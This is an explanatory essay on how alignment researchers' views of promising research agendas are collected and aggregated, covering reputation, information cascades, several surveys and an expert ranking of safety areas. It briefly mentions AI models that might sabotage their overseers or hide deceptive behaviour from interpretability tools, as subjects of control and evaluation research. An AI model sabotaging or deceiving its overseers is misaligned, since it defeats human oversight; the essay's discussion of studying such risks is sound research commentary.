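# Structured ways of collecting researchers' judgments about which alignment research agendas are promising

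## How opinions about research agendas form, and the ways of collecting them

AI alignment research tries to make advanced AI systems do what people intend, including systems more capable than the people overseeing them. Researchers in the field follow different research agendas, each a programme of connected questions that they pursue in the hope of making advanced AI systems safe. Mechanistic interpretability, for example, is the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks so that someone could inspect what a model computes instead of guessing from what it writes. Control researchers look for procedures that get useful work out of an early powerful model even if it is trying to sabotage its overseers. Agent foundations is the mathematical study of goals, beliefs and decisions in any sufficiently capable mind, and much of it can be done without an existing model.

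People who back different agendas often make different assumptions about the future. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a catalogue of the field with some 800 links, records for many agendas a "theory of change", meaning the steps by which the work would reduce danger, and a target case, meaning how badly its backers assume things will go. Control aims at the worst case. For "iterative alignment", the everyday industrial practice of nudging a model by optimising its output, the theory of change is mostly a list of assumptions: that making a system capable is harder than aligning it, that models will not manage to deceive at the first attempt, and that they learn roughly human concepts. The practice may be nearly enough if those assumptions hold, but a great deal more of it may not help if they fail.

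Results on today's models cannot easily show which it will be, because the systems that matter most for the argument do not exist yet. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* argues that without a mature science of AI, no institution can reliably tell real solutions from fake ones. It adds that some parts of a design will have to work on the first high-stakes attempt in the real world, so the decisive test comes too late to guide the choice. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, a grant announcement, takes a different view. It defends releasing gradually stronger models on the ground that this reveals problems early and gives concrete evidence of what works.

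Some evidence does arrive early. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on sparse autoencoders, a technique for splitting a network's activity into parts that a person can read, and gave the technique lower priority. The results were a much stronger test of the technique than of the interpretability agenda, and members of the team published a revised plan for interpretability later that year.

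People disagree about an agenda's promise, meaning how much good they expect further work on it to do. A vital agenda with 500 people working on it may gain little from one more, while a minor one with three may gain a lot from a fourth. Surveys, funds and markets define promise differently, and in some of them it is unclear whether the term refers to the value of the whole agenda or of adding one more person.

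### Reputation as a working method

Most judgments about which agendas are promising form informally. Informal reputation is the standing an agenda gains through conversation, citation, hiring and the visible choices of respected people. It is partly gossip, but the field has relied on it for most of its choices, so it deserves the same scrutiny as the formal alternatives.

A few opinions count for much more than the rest. AE Studio, a software consultancy with its own alignment research team, keeps a timeline of its history on its website, and the heading for 2023 is that Eliezer Yudkowsky had called its work "not obviously stupid". Yudkowsky was among the first people to argue that advanced AI could kill everyone. The company would only feature that remark if it expected readers to take it as praise from someone who seldom gives any. Yudkowsky has often complained that the field's only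 way to recognise research that is good by his standards is for him to look at it personally, which does not scale.

Opinions spread from people like him by several routes. Newcomers pick them up from mentors, courses and forums. MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers with established researchers, reported around the end of 2024 that personal recommendations were its largest source of applicants, ahead of posts on X and introductory courses. Funders hear opinions when they ask for references. Inside the companies, researchers' own tastes strongly influence what gets worked on. Arb Research quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that he very rarely gets to have anybody work on anything, because researchers work on what they are going to work on.

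Collecting judgments through conversation costs almost nothing, and it brings out information that nobody publishes, such as which experiments failed or which codebases only their author can run. It also lets people judge the researcher as well as the idea, which is sensible when a project's first plan will probably not survive its first year and much depends on what the researcher does next. Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry in its catalogue, the most thorough written map of the field, and used only public information. It says that one purpose of the catalogue is to help readers find whom to talk to for actual information.

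*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* is a good written example of such judgment. The essay calls mechanistic interpretability probably the most broadly respected direction in the field. It expresses respect for Paul Christiano, a former head of OpenAI's alignment team, but sets aside his mathematical programme on the grounds that nearly all progress in deep learning has been empirical, so progress in alignment probably will be too. The essay rightly separates its opinion of Christiano from its opinion of his programme, but its argument against the programme is a guess based on the history of a neighbouring field, and readers who repeat the conclusion will usually leave out that it rests on a guess.

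The method can fail when people pass on verdicts without the reasons behind them. Prestige can also distort judgments, and experiments on peer review have measured how much a famous name raises a paper's scores. Reputations are also hard to read correctly. CaML's *Community polls on alignment controversies II* began from the observation that people its organisers had talked to had very different intuitions about where the alignment community stood. If insiders disagree about what other insiders think, someone should check the claim that "the field considers this promising" before acting on it.

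### The complaint about easy problems

John Wentworth's essay *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) is the most combative account of where informal judgment leads. Wentworth, an alignment theorist, starts with the old joke about the drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight because that is where the light is. He argues that most alignment researchers similarly work on easy problems and neglect the ones that might decide whether humanity survives.

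His main explanation is a story about two newcomers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even where nobody can check the answer. She learns why the problem is hard, sees correctly that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for governance work. Bob spends the same months on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a weaker judge can assess the answer. He gets toy results, feels that he is making progress, and gets his next grant. When this happens across a whole field, it fills up with people like Bob, even if nobody is lazy or dishonest. Funders can measure whether Bob has made progress on something but not whether it helps, so they reward measurable progress.

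Wentworth adds two more mechanisms. The first is a reflex in which a researcher glimpses the hardest part of a problem, sees no way to approach it within a few seconds, turns back to something easier, and justifies the choice afterward. The second is self-interest. He imagines the head of an AI company consulting two safety thinkers, one whose views rule out racing to build powerful AI and one whose views, read loosely, permit it. The company officially adopts the permissive view, and that agenda gains jobs, money and standing for reasons unrelated to its merits.

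The story of Alice and Bob is plausible, but it has almost no empirical evidence behind it. Wentworth assumes that the field is searching in the wrong place and refers readers to other essays for the argument. He also grants that the easy problems could be the right ones. His essay still supports a useful claim, though a narrower one than its title suggests. An agenda with quick, visible results would become popular whether or not it was promising, so popularity is weak evidence of promise.

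One reader who reviewed *The Field of AI Alignment* about a year later gave it minus four points and objected that it gets checkable facts wrong, such as the technical background of MATS scholars. Wentworth had blamed recruitment through university clubs, but MATS's figures put undergraduates at about a fifth of its recent scholars. The reviewer also argued that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is correct prioritisation by tractability. Another reviewer gave the essay plus four and found its criticism of recruiting insightful. Other researchers make the opposite diagnosis, that the field's great mistake was to spend years on abstract theory with no contact with real models. They think persisting with a doomed theoretical programme has done as much harm as drifting towards easy experiments.

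Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied in the comments on the essay that most work in most fields is poor, often predictably so, and that a few people do good work anyway. His example was AI research. For a long time many academics looked down on simply making language models bigger, and the 2020 paper that measured how performance improves with scale went almost unnoticed, yet progress was alarmingly fast. Wentworth answered that he was worried about bad work winning the most attention, not about how much of it there was. Gao's example also counts against that worry, since by his account the celebrated work in AI was for years not the work that mattered.

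The two then discussed particular agendas and agreed that interpretability might succeed, though Wentworth thought it would need about ten times as long as the field has. Gao named four other directions he thought plausibly good, including scalable oversight, research on supervising systems that outperform their supervisors. Wentworth called all four basically useless for aligning AI much smarter than people. Both know the material well, and no available result could have shown either to be wrong.

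### The case for neglected approaches

AE Studio makes a related complaint. It argues that nobody knows which ideas will solve alignment, and that talent and money are concentrated on a few consensus agendas even though the space of plausible directions is vast and mostly unexplored. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* gives this argument some support, since the researchers who responded did not think that current agendas cover the space well. AE Studio would rather try many overlooked problems, each with a small chance of being the one that matters, whereas Wentworth wants to recruit people who can see the right problem.

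Thirty independent long shots with a 3% chance each give about a 60% chance that at least one succeeds. This result depends heavily on each shot's chance of success, which nobody has measured. At 0.1% each, the same thirty shots give about a 3% chance. The calculation also assumes that the shots fail for unrelated reasons, but thirty projects that share a false assumption about how future AI will work are closer to one shot than to thirty.

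The difference in staffing supports AE Studio's argument. Shallow Review's catalogue entry, *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, lists about 15 full-time staff for the programme, against a rough count of more than 500 for iterative alignment. One of the programme's projects tries to make models less deceptive by bringing their internal representations of themselves and others closer together. The idea is odd enough that it might struggle to collect endorsements before it has results.

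The main reply is that a direction may be neglected because people overlooked it, or because they tried it, failed and told nobody. Researchers publish dead ends much less often than successes, so private conversation is often the only way for outsiders to find out which happened. Some theorists who dislike mainstream research also warn each other that it is probably mainstream for a reason, since it finds things in real networks and produces demonstrations that people can argue over. AE Studio has a stake in its recommendation because it runs that kind of programme, though this doesn't refute its argument.

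OpenAI has since made a similar argument for funding a range of approaches. It gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by the UK's AI Security Institute, and said that the field needs "uncorrelated" work because nobody knows which approaches will last. The whole fund exceeds £27 million, and a typical project gets between £50,000 and £1 million. Even funders who want to support neglected approaches have to choose among them, and The Alignment Project relies on expert review to do so.

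### The arithmetic of listening to each other

A small model shows how herding can happen among honest people who reason perfectly, even if none of them is vain or timid.

Suppose the field must choose between two agendas, A and B, which are equally likely to be the better one. Each person has a private signal, perhaps from an afternoon spent with the code, that points to the better agenda 70% of the time. The signals are independent. People announce their verdicts in turn. Each person hears all the earlier verdicts but not the reasons behind them, combines them correctly with their own signal, and follows their own signal if the evidence is tied.

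The first speaker has only her own signal, so she reports it. The second speaker also reports his own signal, because it either agrees with her verdict or cancels it out, and in a tie he goes with his own. Suppose both say A and the third speaker's signal points to B. She is outweighed two to one, so she says A, as she would have done whatever her signal was. The fourth speaker therefore learns nothing from her verdict. He has the same two earlier signals to go on, so he also says A regardless of his own. Everyone after him does the same, and what they know privately never reaches the others. This is an information cascade, a sequence of choices in which later people follow earlier ones and ignore what they know themselves.

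If the first two speakers disagree, their verdicts cancel and the third starts afresh. So the outcome turns on which comes first, two matching right signals or two matching wrong ones:

- two right signals: 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49
- two wrong signals: 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09
- chance that the group settles on the wrong agenda: 0.09 ÷ (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 0.16

The group reaches the wrong answer about 16% of the time, and adding speakers does not help, because a cascade has begun by the tenth speaker in nearly 99% of cases. If people with the same signals instead vote independently and honestly by secret ballot, the majority is wrong about 10% of the time with nine voters and about 2% with 25.

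So a hundred people endorsing agenda A in a row may provide only as much evidence as two people would. An outsider who understood the process would be about 84% sure of A after the second endorsement and no surer after the hundredth, while one who mistook all hundred for independent opinions would be practically certain.

Cascades are less of a problem in real fields than in the model, because researchers give reasons for their opinions and so share some of their private knowledge. A cascade is also easy to break because it rests on so little evidence. Anyone whom the others know to be right 90% of the time has better evidence than the whole queue and can break the cascade, as can one well-publicised negative result. Secret ballots, however, work less well in practice than in the model. They stop voters from copying each other during the vote, but the voters may already have taken their opinions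 from the same source. Suppose that on half of all questions the 25 voters take their opinion from the same essay, which is right 70% of the time, and on the other half they judge independently. The majority is then wrong on about 16% of questions, no better than the cascade.

### Four ways of asking

Structured elicitation means asking chosen people fixed questions and combining their answers by a stated rule into a single number or ranking, called an aggregate. Alignment researchers and their funders have tried four main forms of elicitation.

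A survey puts the same questions to many people, usually in private, and reports averages or the spread of answers. It costs little to run, is closer to a secret ballot than the other methods, and can show disagreement that people don't voice in conversation. But respondents lose nothing by answering carelessly, and someone who has worked on an agenda for three years counts the same as someone who has read only its title.

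In grantmaker scoring, a fund's staff or advisers read and score a particular proposal, and a rule such as an average with a cut-off converts the scores into funding decisions. Scores can reflect the applicant as well as the idea, as informal reputation does. Scorers may also have talked to each other first, which brings back some of the cascade.

Forecasting questions replace "is this good?" with a question about an event that somebody can check, such as whether a team will publish a certain result by the end of next year. Each forecaster gives a probability, and on the agreed date the question is resolved, meaning that a stated outcome or a named judge settles it. Nobody can observe the value of research directly, so the question writer often has to use a proxy outcome, something measurable that stands in for value, such as a citation count. Forecasters then have an incentive to predict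 citations without considering the value of the research.

A prediction market gives people a financial stake in their judgments. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays, say, $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents corresponds roughly to a 30% chance. Someone with good reason to think the true chance is 50% can buy at 30 cents and expect to gain 20 cents per contract. This gives traders a reason to act on what they privately know. But the price is public, so traders can defer to it just as people defer to a reputation. With few traders, the price may reflect little more than the views of those who happened to take part.

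### Three questions for any of them

Whatever the method, it helps to know who answered, what exactly they answered, and what would show the answer to be wrong.

A poll's results depend on who answers, because research agendas have very different reputations in different communities. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, says that until quite recently most academics dismissed the alignment community as "very fringe". Polls of machine learning professors and alignment researchers at that time would have given opposite judgments of the same agendas. Even a panel described as "alignment researchers" can be broad. The 15 people who answered CaML's poll in advance included the blogger Scott Alexander and Jeff Sebo, a professor at New York University. Such a panel may be well suited to some questions, but it would be a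 strange choice for deciding between two interpretability techniques.

The exact wording of a question matters because "promising" can mean likely to succeed, valuable if it succeeds, or worth another $100,000 now. A crowded, respectable agenda might rank first by one of these measures and last by another. The list of options also matters, because respondents can't rate an agenda that the organisers left out. Arb Research admit that they try to include early and hard-to-describe work but mostly fail, and instead capture problems on which one can already write a paper. A survey that borrowed such a list would reproduce the streetlight effect Wentworth describes through its choice of options, before anyone answered it.

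A forecast is designed so that an outcome can show it wrong, which is usually not true of a survey rating of promise. Some questions fall between the two and are harder to judge. In the discussion of Wentworth's essay, for example, someone proposed forecasting how much the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, would like a piece of research if asked in five years. That question has a definite resolution, but it tests whether forecasters can predict the institute's opinion, so a funder who distrusts the institute would learn almost nothing about the research.

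When outcomes are known, forecasters can score their predictions. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About 70% of the things a well-calibrated person calls 70% likely come true. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. Lower scores are better; a perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who says 50% to everything scores 0.25.

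Calibration alone is not enough. In a hypothetical example, twenty funded projects each promise a working prototype, and fourteen deliver. One forecaster said 70% for every project, so she is perfectly calibrated, and her Brier score is (14 × 0.3² + 6 × 0.7²) ÷ 20 = 0.21. Her colleague said 90% for ten of the projects, of which nine delivered, and 50% for the other ten, of which five did. He is also perfectly calibrated, but his score is better, at 0.17, because he could tell the ten safer projects from the ten with even odds. His forecasts would be more useful to a funder who had money for only ten projects.

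## The 2024 AE Studio survey of alignment researchers

In early 2024, AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, asking how promising they found the main approaches in their field and what they guessed their peers thought. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports their answers and those of about 250 people in effective altruism (EA), a movement concerned with doing the most good with limited resources.

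AE Studio found almost all of its respondents by posting on LessWrong and the EA Forum, two discussion sites popular with people in the field. *Survey for alignment researchers*, its call for respondents, offered each researcher a $40 donation to an AI safety organisation of their choice and a personal report comparing their answers with everyone else's. Only researchers with current funding earned the donation. The 93 donations totalled $3,720. AE Studio estimated that the form would take 10 to 15 minutes, though one person timed it at 30.

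The anonymous form had three parts. Respondents described their background, filled in standard questionnaires on personality and moral values, and rated their agreement with statements about alignment on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They rated these statements twice, once to give their own opinion ("I think…") and once to guess the community's ("I think the community believes…"). They also rated how promising they found several broad groups of research approaches, which AE Studio took from an earlier edition of the Shallow Review catalogue.

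### What the researchers thought

AE Studio reports that fewer than one in ten respondents thought alignment research was on track to solve the problem before AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most things people can). The most common answer was "somewhat disagree". Respondents also tended to disagree that current agendas cover the plausible approaches well, though AE Studio gives no percentage for this. More than 60% supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, and more than 55% wanted alignment to become more multidisciplinary.

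Respondents most favoured interpretability and evaluations (tests of what a model can do and tends to do). Practical methods for making models behave, such as removing deception, fine-tuning, and editing a model's internals, came next. Respondents were less enthusiastic about getting AI systems to solve alignment themselves, the idea behind OpenAI's superalignment programme. Theoretical work came last, including provably safe designs and corrigibility (designing systems that let people correct them).

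MATS, the training programme, responded that applicants and prospective mentors for its summer 2024 round had similar priorities, favouring work on understanding existing models over theory. This makes it less likely that AE Studio's results simply reflect who happened to fill in its survey, but AE Studio's respondents and the MATS groups come from the same small community and probably overlap.

AE Studio made the ranking by converting each rating into points, from −2 for "very unpromising" to +2 for "very promising", and adding them up. Totals like these hide disagreement. An agenda that 30 people rate "very promising" and 30 rate "very unpromising" scores zero, the same as one that leaves all 60 indifferent. A funder looking for long shots might be interested only in the first.

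### Guessing what the others think

People can be wrong about their colleagues' opinions, and a survey that asks only for their own views won't reveal it. The guesses about the community make it possible to check. In an invented example, 100 researchers say whether agenda C deserves more people, and then guess what the community thinks:

| Answer | Own view | Guess about the community |
|---|---|---|
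| Strongly agree | 20 | 0 |
| Somewhat agree | 40 | 10 |
| Neutral | 20 | 30 |
| Somewhat disagree | 15 | 50 |
| Strongly disagree | 5 | 10 |

On the scale from −2 to +2, the average opinion is +0.55 and the average guess is −0.60. Sixty people support the agenda and sixty think the community opposes it, so at least 20 people support it while believing that most of their peers don't. They might keep quiet or leave the idea out of a grant application, and their silence would seem to confirm everyone else's guess. If the gap were reversed, most people would privately doubt an agenda that they thought everyone else believed in, which can happen after an information cascade.

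AE Studio found several gaps between respondents' own views and what they thought their peers believed. Most respondents did not expect AGI within five years but thought that their peers did. They mostly disagreed that alignment research and work on making AI more capable are mutually exclusive, but expected the community to agree. They overestimated how much their peers value high intelligence compared with a strong work ethic or the ability to collaborate. They were also more hopeful about significant progress on alignment before AGI than they expected others to be. Mistakes like these can affect what people work on. For example, a researcher who wrongly thinks that all her colleagues expect AGI by 2029 may drop a ten-year project because she assumes nobody would fund it.

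The guesses about how promising respondents would find each approach, however, were close to the real answers. AE Studio calls the respondents well-calibrated, a looser use of the word than in forecasting. The match is evidence that respondents really do prefer interpretability and evaluations to theory and know that this preference exists, but not that the preference is correct. Anyone could have guessed it from job adverts and the topics of recent papers, whether or not the popular approaches work.

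A group's guesses about its members' views can match those views perfectly even if the members know nothing about each other. If each of the 100 researchers in the example assumed that the community agreed with them and gave the same answer twice, the two columns would be identical. Psychologists call this kind of projection the false consensus effect. AE Studio wanted to look for it, but comparing group totals can't detect it. Respondents can't have only been projecting, because they guessed wrong on other questions. AE Studio published the anonymised data in a public repository, *alignment survey dashboard*, so someone could estimate how much they projected by comparing each person's two answers.

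The format can also make reasonable predictions look wrong. If half the community strongly agrees with a statement and half strongly disagrees, a well-informed respondent might guess "neutral", and the two columns will look completely different. AE Studio suggests that a future version could ask people to predict the whole spread of answers.

### Who filled in the form

One reader quit the survey partway through because it was long and had compulsory questions they didn't want to answer. They expected many established researchers to ignore a form from a little-known, for-profit newcomer, leaving AE Studio with more junior respondents who had time to spare. AE Studio replied that its respondents included people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and about twenty other organisations. About 80% were funded for their work, and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year. AE Studio added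 that $40 for 15 minutes amounts to giving $160 an hour to a good cause.

The reply is a good answer to the suspicion that the respondents were mostly hobbyists, but it doesn't show that they resembled the field as a whole. An employer was listed even if only one respondent worked there, and only about 40% of the sample had been involved in alignment for two years or more. Because the invitation was open to anyone, it's also impossible to know how many people saw it and ignored it.

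The donations may have affected who took part. In the EA Forum discussion of *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, one respondent said they had heard about the form in the chat group of AI Safety Camp, a research programme whose funding was then in doubt. They filled it in largely for the $40, although they weren't sure they counted as an alignment researcher. AI Safety Camp received 37 of the 93 donations. AE Studio pointed out that only 7 of 124 respondents had said they were involved with the programme, and that its key results held when it filtered the data in various ways. Filtering changed some other results. The same respondent found that about 55% of those who had published a paper supported a pause or slowdown, compared with about 75% of those who hadn't.

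An unrepresentative sample is a particular problem for the prediction questions. Respondents were guessing about the whole community, but AE Studio could compare their guesses only with the answers of people who took the survey, so a correct guess might look wrong.

This may well have happened in the EA half of the survey. Respondents guessed that the EA community would find AI risk especially promising, but their own ratings put global health and animal welfare ahead of it. A researcher from Rethink Priorities, which runs much larger surveys of the movement, replied with data from more than 500 people working at EA organisations and 800 doing direct work. Both groups gave AI risk and biosecurity the highest priority, which is closer to the guesses of AE Studio's respondents than to their own ratings. AE Studio answered that the two surveys used different questions, and it changed its headline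 to describe EAs as not "collectively aligned" about longtermism rather than as having "lukewarm views" about it. Some apparent mistakes about alignment researchers, such as the one about AGI timelines, could have the same explanation.

### From "off track" to "fund this"

In its write-up, AE Studio acknowledges its interest in neglected approaches and says these approaches would probably all belong in the theory group, which respondents ranked last. It warns readers not to conclude that everyone should abandon theory, since the ranking shows only what an "idiosyncratic set" of current researchers thinks about a fixed list of options.

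This is a sensible warning, but it applies equally to the same respondents' answer about whether the field is on track, which AE Studio treats as support for neglected approaches. AE Studio also suspects that researchers prefer interpretability and evaluations because progress there is tangible and prestigious, which may be true but is a guess about their motives. The company deserves credit for publishing an unwelcome ranking along with the data critics need to check it.

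AE Studio's later descriptions of the survey are less careful. On one copy of its website, the company calls the respondents "top alignment researchers", although most of them had been involved in the field for less than two years. It also uses the poll in *Science advances one funeral at a time*, an essay from November 2024, to argue that the field needs people willing to pursue ideas that initially sound ridiculous. The essay lists scientists whose colleagues wrongly dismissed them. One commenter replied that for every such story there are several exciting claims that experts rightly rejected, such as neutrinos travelling faster than light.

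A researcher can think that the field is off track without thinking that a particular new agenda deserves money. She might expect AGI to arrive too soon, in which case slowing AI development would help more than any new agenda. She might also think that an existing agenda is excellent but has a tenth of the staff it needs. Suppose she believes that another $1 million would raise interpretability's chance of solving alignment from 5% to 6%, and an untested idea's chance from 0.1% to 0.3%. She would say that the field was off track and still give the money to interpretability. The answers about poor coverage better support trying something new, but they don't show which of the missing approaches are any good.

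The ratings of promise are also inconclusive. The Rethink Priorities researcher pointed out that respondents could rate everything very promising, and that some might call young ventures promising while wanting most of the money to go to established ones. AE Studio conceded that it would trust Rethink Priorities' question about resources more than its own question about promise when deciding what to do.

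The pessimism of early 2024 may also be out of date. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job because he thinks current strategies will be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. These are only two people, and Transformer argues that some of the biggest problems are far from solved. But if the survey were repeated now, more than one in ten respondents might think the field is on track.

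### Two polls from 2026

Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML) wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings. In June 2026, *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward, 2026) asked forum readers for their views to help CaML decide where to focus. For a second round in July, CaML put 14 statements privately to a panel of researchers, then put the same statements and one more to readers of the EA Forum. CaML had announced a panel of 15, but its report comparing the two groups, *What is the alignment community thinking*, lists 14 panellists. Forum readers cast 1,444 votes, a little under 100 per statement, on a scale from −5 to +5.

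One of the statements about research directions was that deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from mechanistic interpretability tools. Among forum voters, 84% agreed. The panel's average rating was close to neutral, at +0.4, but individual ratings varied widely. One panellist thought the danger would arise only under strong training pressure or if the AI had great influence over training. These results are compatible with the 2024 ranking, because people can find interpretability promising while doubting that it will work on a deceptive model.

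CaML also asked whether research on s-risks, meaning risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, was on track. Only 3 of 73 forum voters agreed that it was, and the panelists also disagreed on average. One commenter blamed the lack of clear feedback loops, which makes it hard to tell whether the field is making any progress.

The two groups differed most on whether s-risk work matters more at the margin than work on x-risks, which threaten humanity's survival or its long-term future. CaML said the question was about where the next dollar is best spent, which is much clearer than asking what is promising. The forum average was −1.2 and the panel average +1.2. Commenter Howie Lempel counted about five panellists who worked mainly on animal welfare or digital sentience, and at least two more who focused on suffering in other ways. He doubted that anyone would say close to half of core alignment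 researchers worked on such things. CaML accepted the point and offered to make it clearer at the top of the report. The gap on s-risks therefore probably reflects CaML's choice of panellists more than any difference between experts and forum readers.

CaML started the polls because people disagreed about what the alignment community thought, but it asked voters only for their own opinions. A prediction question like AE Studio's would have shown how accurately people guessed the community's views.

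The other recent survey was more directly about resources. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports answers from 59 people who attended the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in work on existential risk. Respondents could choose up to three of 14 sub-fields as most in need of significantly more resources. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth, while advocacy, policy and governance were among the top choices. Respondents did not necessarily have a low opinion of technical research. One explained that all the issues were extremely important and that their answers about risk areas focused on what seemed most neglected. The options were too broad to help anyone choose between alignment agendas.

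A critic argued that the summit had mostly invited people with similar views, and that widely read memos sent to them had promoted one of the survey's most popular priorities, which was to prevent people from using AI to seize power. He also suspected that some respondents had asked for more of everything while others had divided up a fixed budget. The organiser agreed with him about who was invited, but thought many had probably answered before reading the memos.

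### Seventeen interviews

McLean (2024) took a slower approach in *Big Picture AI Safety*, interviewing 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 with a standard list of questions. He asked which research direction or other activity would reduce existential risk the most, how it would do so, and whether it could backfire. He also asked them to answer from their own understanding rather than defer to others. AE Studio tried to separate respondents' own opinions from what they thought others believed by asking about both, whereas McLean relied on his interviewees to make that separation themselves.

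They were most excited about mechanistic interpretability, black-box evaluations (tests that don't look inside the model) and governance research. AE Studio's respondents also put interpretability and evaluations at the top. It's mildly reassuring that two such different methods gave similar results, although both drew on the same community at about the same time.

The interviews are more useful for learning the reasons behind such preferences. Seven people expected the first human-level AI to be broadly similar to current language models. Two of them thought the field should concentrate on that possibility regardless of how likely it was, because researchers can already study language models but not a system that nobody has invented. On AE Studio's form, someone with this view might rate interpretability "very promising", and so might someone confident that its findings would carry over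 to any future system. A funder would want to know the difference, since the first person's support depends on what researchers can study today.

McLean chose interviewees who were diverse, senior and easy to reach. Many of them criticised the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the main sources of theoretical alignment work, but nobody from the institute was available to respond. He gradually changed the questions, and not every subject came up in every conversation. When he reports that seven people held a view, he means that at least seven did and thought it worth mentioning. The other ten may have disagreed or never discussed it.

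## The 2025 expert rating of 105 safety research areas

AE Studio's respondents rated a few broad groups of approaches, but a funder usually has to choose between narrower options, such as two kinds of interpretability research. In May 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published a ranking of much narrower areas. For *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 specialists to rate areas from a list of 105, scoring separately how important each area is and how much progress a fixed sum of money would bring. They call the field "AI reliability and security", although the paper's abstract for ICML 2025, a machine learning conference, calls it "safety and security".

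### Building the list and the panel

O'Brien and colleagues took much of their first draft of the list from a 2024 review of open problems in the safety of large language models. In one-to-one conversations that autumn, about 15 experts suggested areas to add, remove or reword, and the team decided which suggestions to follow. The final list has 20 categories, most with between three and seven areas. It covers only technical work on a model or its immediate surroundings, such as the hardware it runs on, and leaves out governance. Respondents later named 16 research directions that weren't on it.

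To find raters, the team collected example papers for each area and invited their first authors and some experienced co-authors. They added names from further reading and from the experts they had consulted. Of the 515 people they invited, 53 (about 10%) took part, fewer than they had hoped. About half of those who described themselves worked in academia, and only one worked mainly for a government.

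Each respondent picked one or more categories that matched their expertise and saw only the areas in those categories. They could skip an area or answer "don't know". The team collected 546 assessments, about ten per respondent but only about five per area.

For each area, respondents rated their agreement with two statements on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The importance statement was that resolving the area's core challenges and implementing the resulting solutions would "significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI, where severe harm meant more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic impact. The tractability statement was that, with an additional targeted investment of about $10 million over the next two years, researchers would make "significant, measurable advancements" on the area's underlying problems.

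O'Brien and colleagues define promise as an area's average importance multiplied by its average tractability, which gives a score between 1 and 25. They ranked only the 76 areas with at least three ratings on both questions. The other 29 include every area under fairness, accountability, ethics, privacy and the safety of systems other than language models. Too few experts rated these 29 areas to tell whether experts think highly of them.

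### Evaluations first, theory last

In this selection from the ranking, the number in brackets is how many people answered the question.

| Rank | Area | Promise | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting new capabilities as models grow | 21.25 | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) |
| 2 | Evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 20.22 | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) |
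| 3 | Evaluations for deception, scheming and persuasion | 20.19 | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) |
| 4 | Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 19.70 | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) |
| 5 | Cyber evaluations | 19.13 | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) |
| 6 | Detecting hidden capabilities | 18.59 | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) |
| 13 | Validating and applying interpretability methods | 17.50 | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) |
| 15 | Control of untrusted models | 17.00 | 4.00 (4) | 4.25 (4) |
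| 32 | Debate | 14.35 | 4.10 (10) | 3.50 (10) |
| 39 | Eliciting latent knowledge | 13.81 | 4.25 (8) | 3.25 (8) |
| 44 | Access control and interface hardening | 13.06 | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) |
| 45 | Verifiable and robust architectures | 13.06 | 3.92 (12) | 3.33 (12) |
| 59 | Embedded agency | 10.96 | 3.55 (11) | 3.09 (11) |
| 60 | Feature and circuit analysis | 10.86 | 3.43 (7) | 3.17 (6) |
| 76 | Optimisation and loss landscape analysis | 4.67 | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) |

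Six of the top ten areas are about measuring dangerous capabilities, and forecasting them ranked first. Tools for monitoring AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks without constant supervision) ranked fourth. All six areas on interactions between several agents ranked in the top 18.

AE Studio's respondents had rated interpretability as a single group, but the IAPS ranking separates its parts, and they are far apart. Checking whether interpretability methods work came 13th. Feature and circuit analysis, which tries to find the parts of a network that represent a concept or carry out a computation, came 60th, although it is much closer to what most people mean by mechanistic interpretability.

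Feature and circuit analysis ranked low, but its seven raters disagreed sharply about its importance. O'Brien and colleagues give the variance of the ratings, and only two sets of seven importance scores fit both the average and the variance: 5, 5, 5, 4, 2, 2, 1 or 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 1, 1. In either case, most of the raters thought the work important, two or three did not, and nobody was neutral.

Debate ranked highest in the scalable oversight category, in 32nd place. Iterated distillation and amplification, in which people use weaker AI systems to help train stronger ones, ranked 47th, and training models on feedback from other models ranked 69th. Yet in its advice to funders, the online summary of IAPS's *Expert Survey* lists "scalable oversight tools" among the best investments for the next two years. This makes sense if the phrase refers to monitoring agents, but respondents rated that work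 under a different heading.

The six areas of alignment theory ranked between 45th and 72nd. They include embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. Raters disagreed most about verifiable architectures, which are AI designs that would allow proofs of safety. At least seven of the twelve raters gave this area the top mark for importance, while at least three gave it a 1 or a 2. The three lowest-ranked areas were all in the general theory of deep learning, which includes the study of why training finds good solutions.

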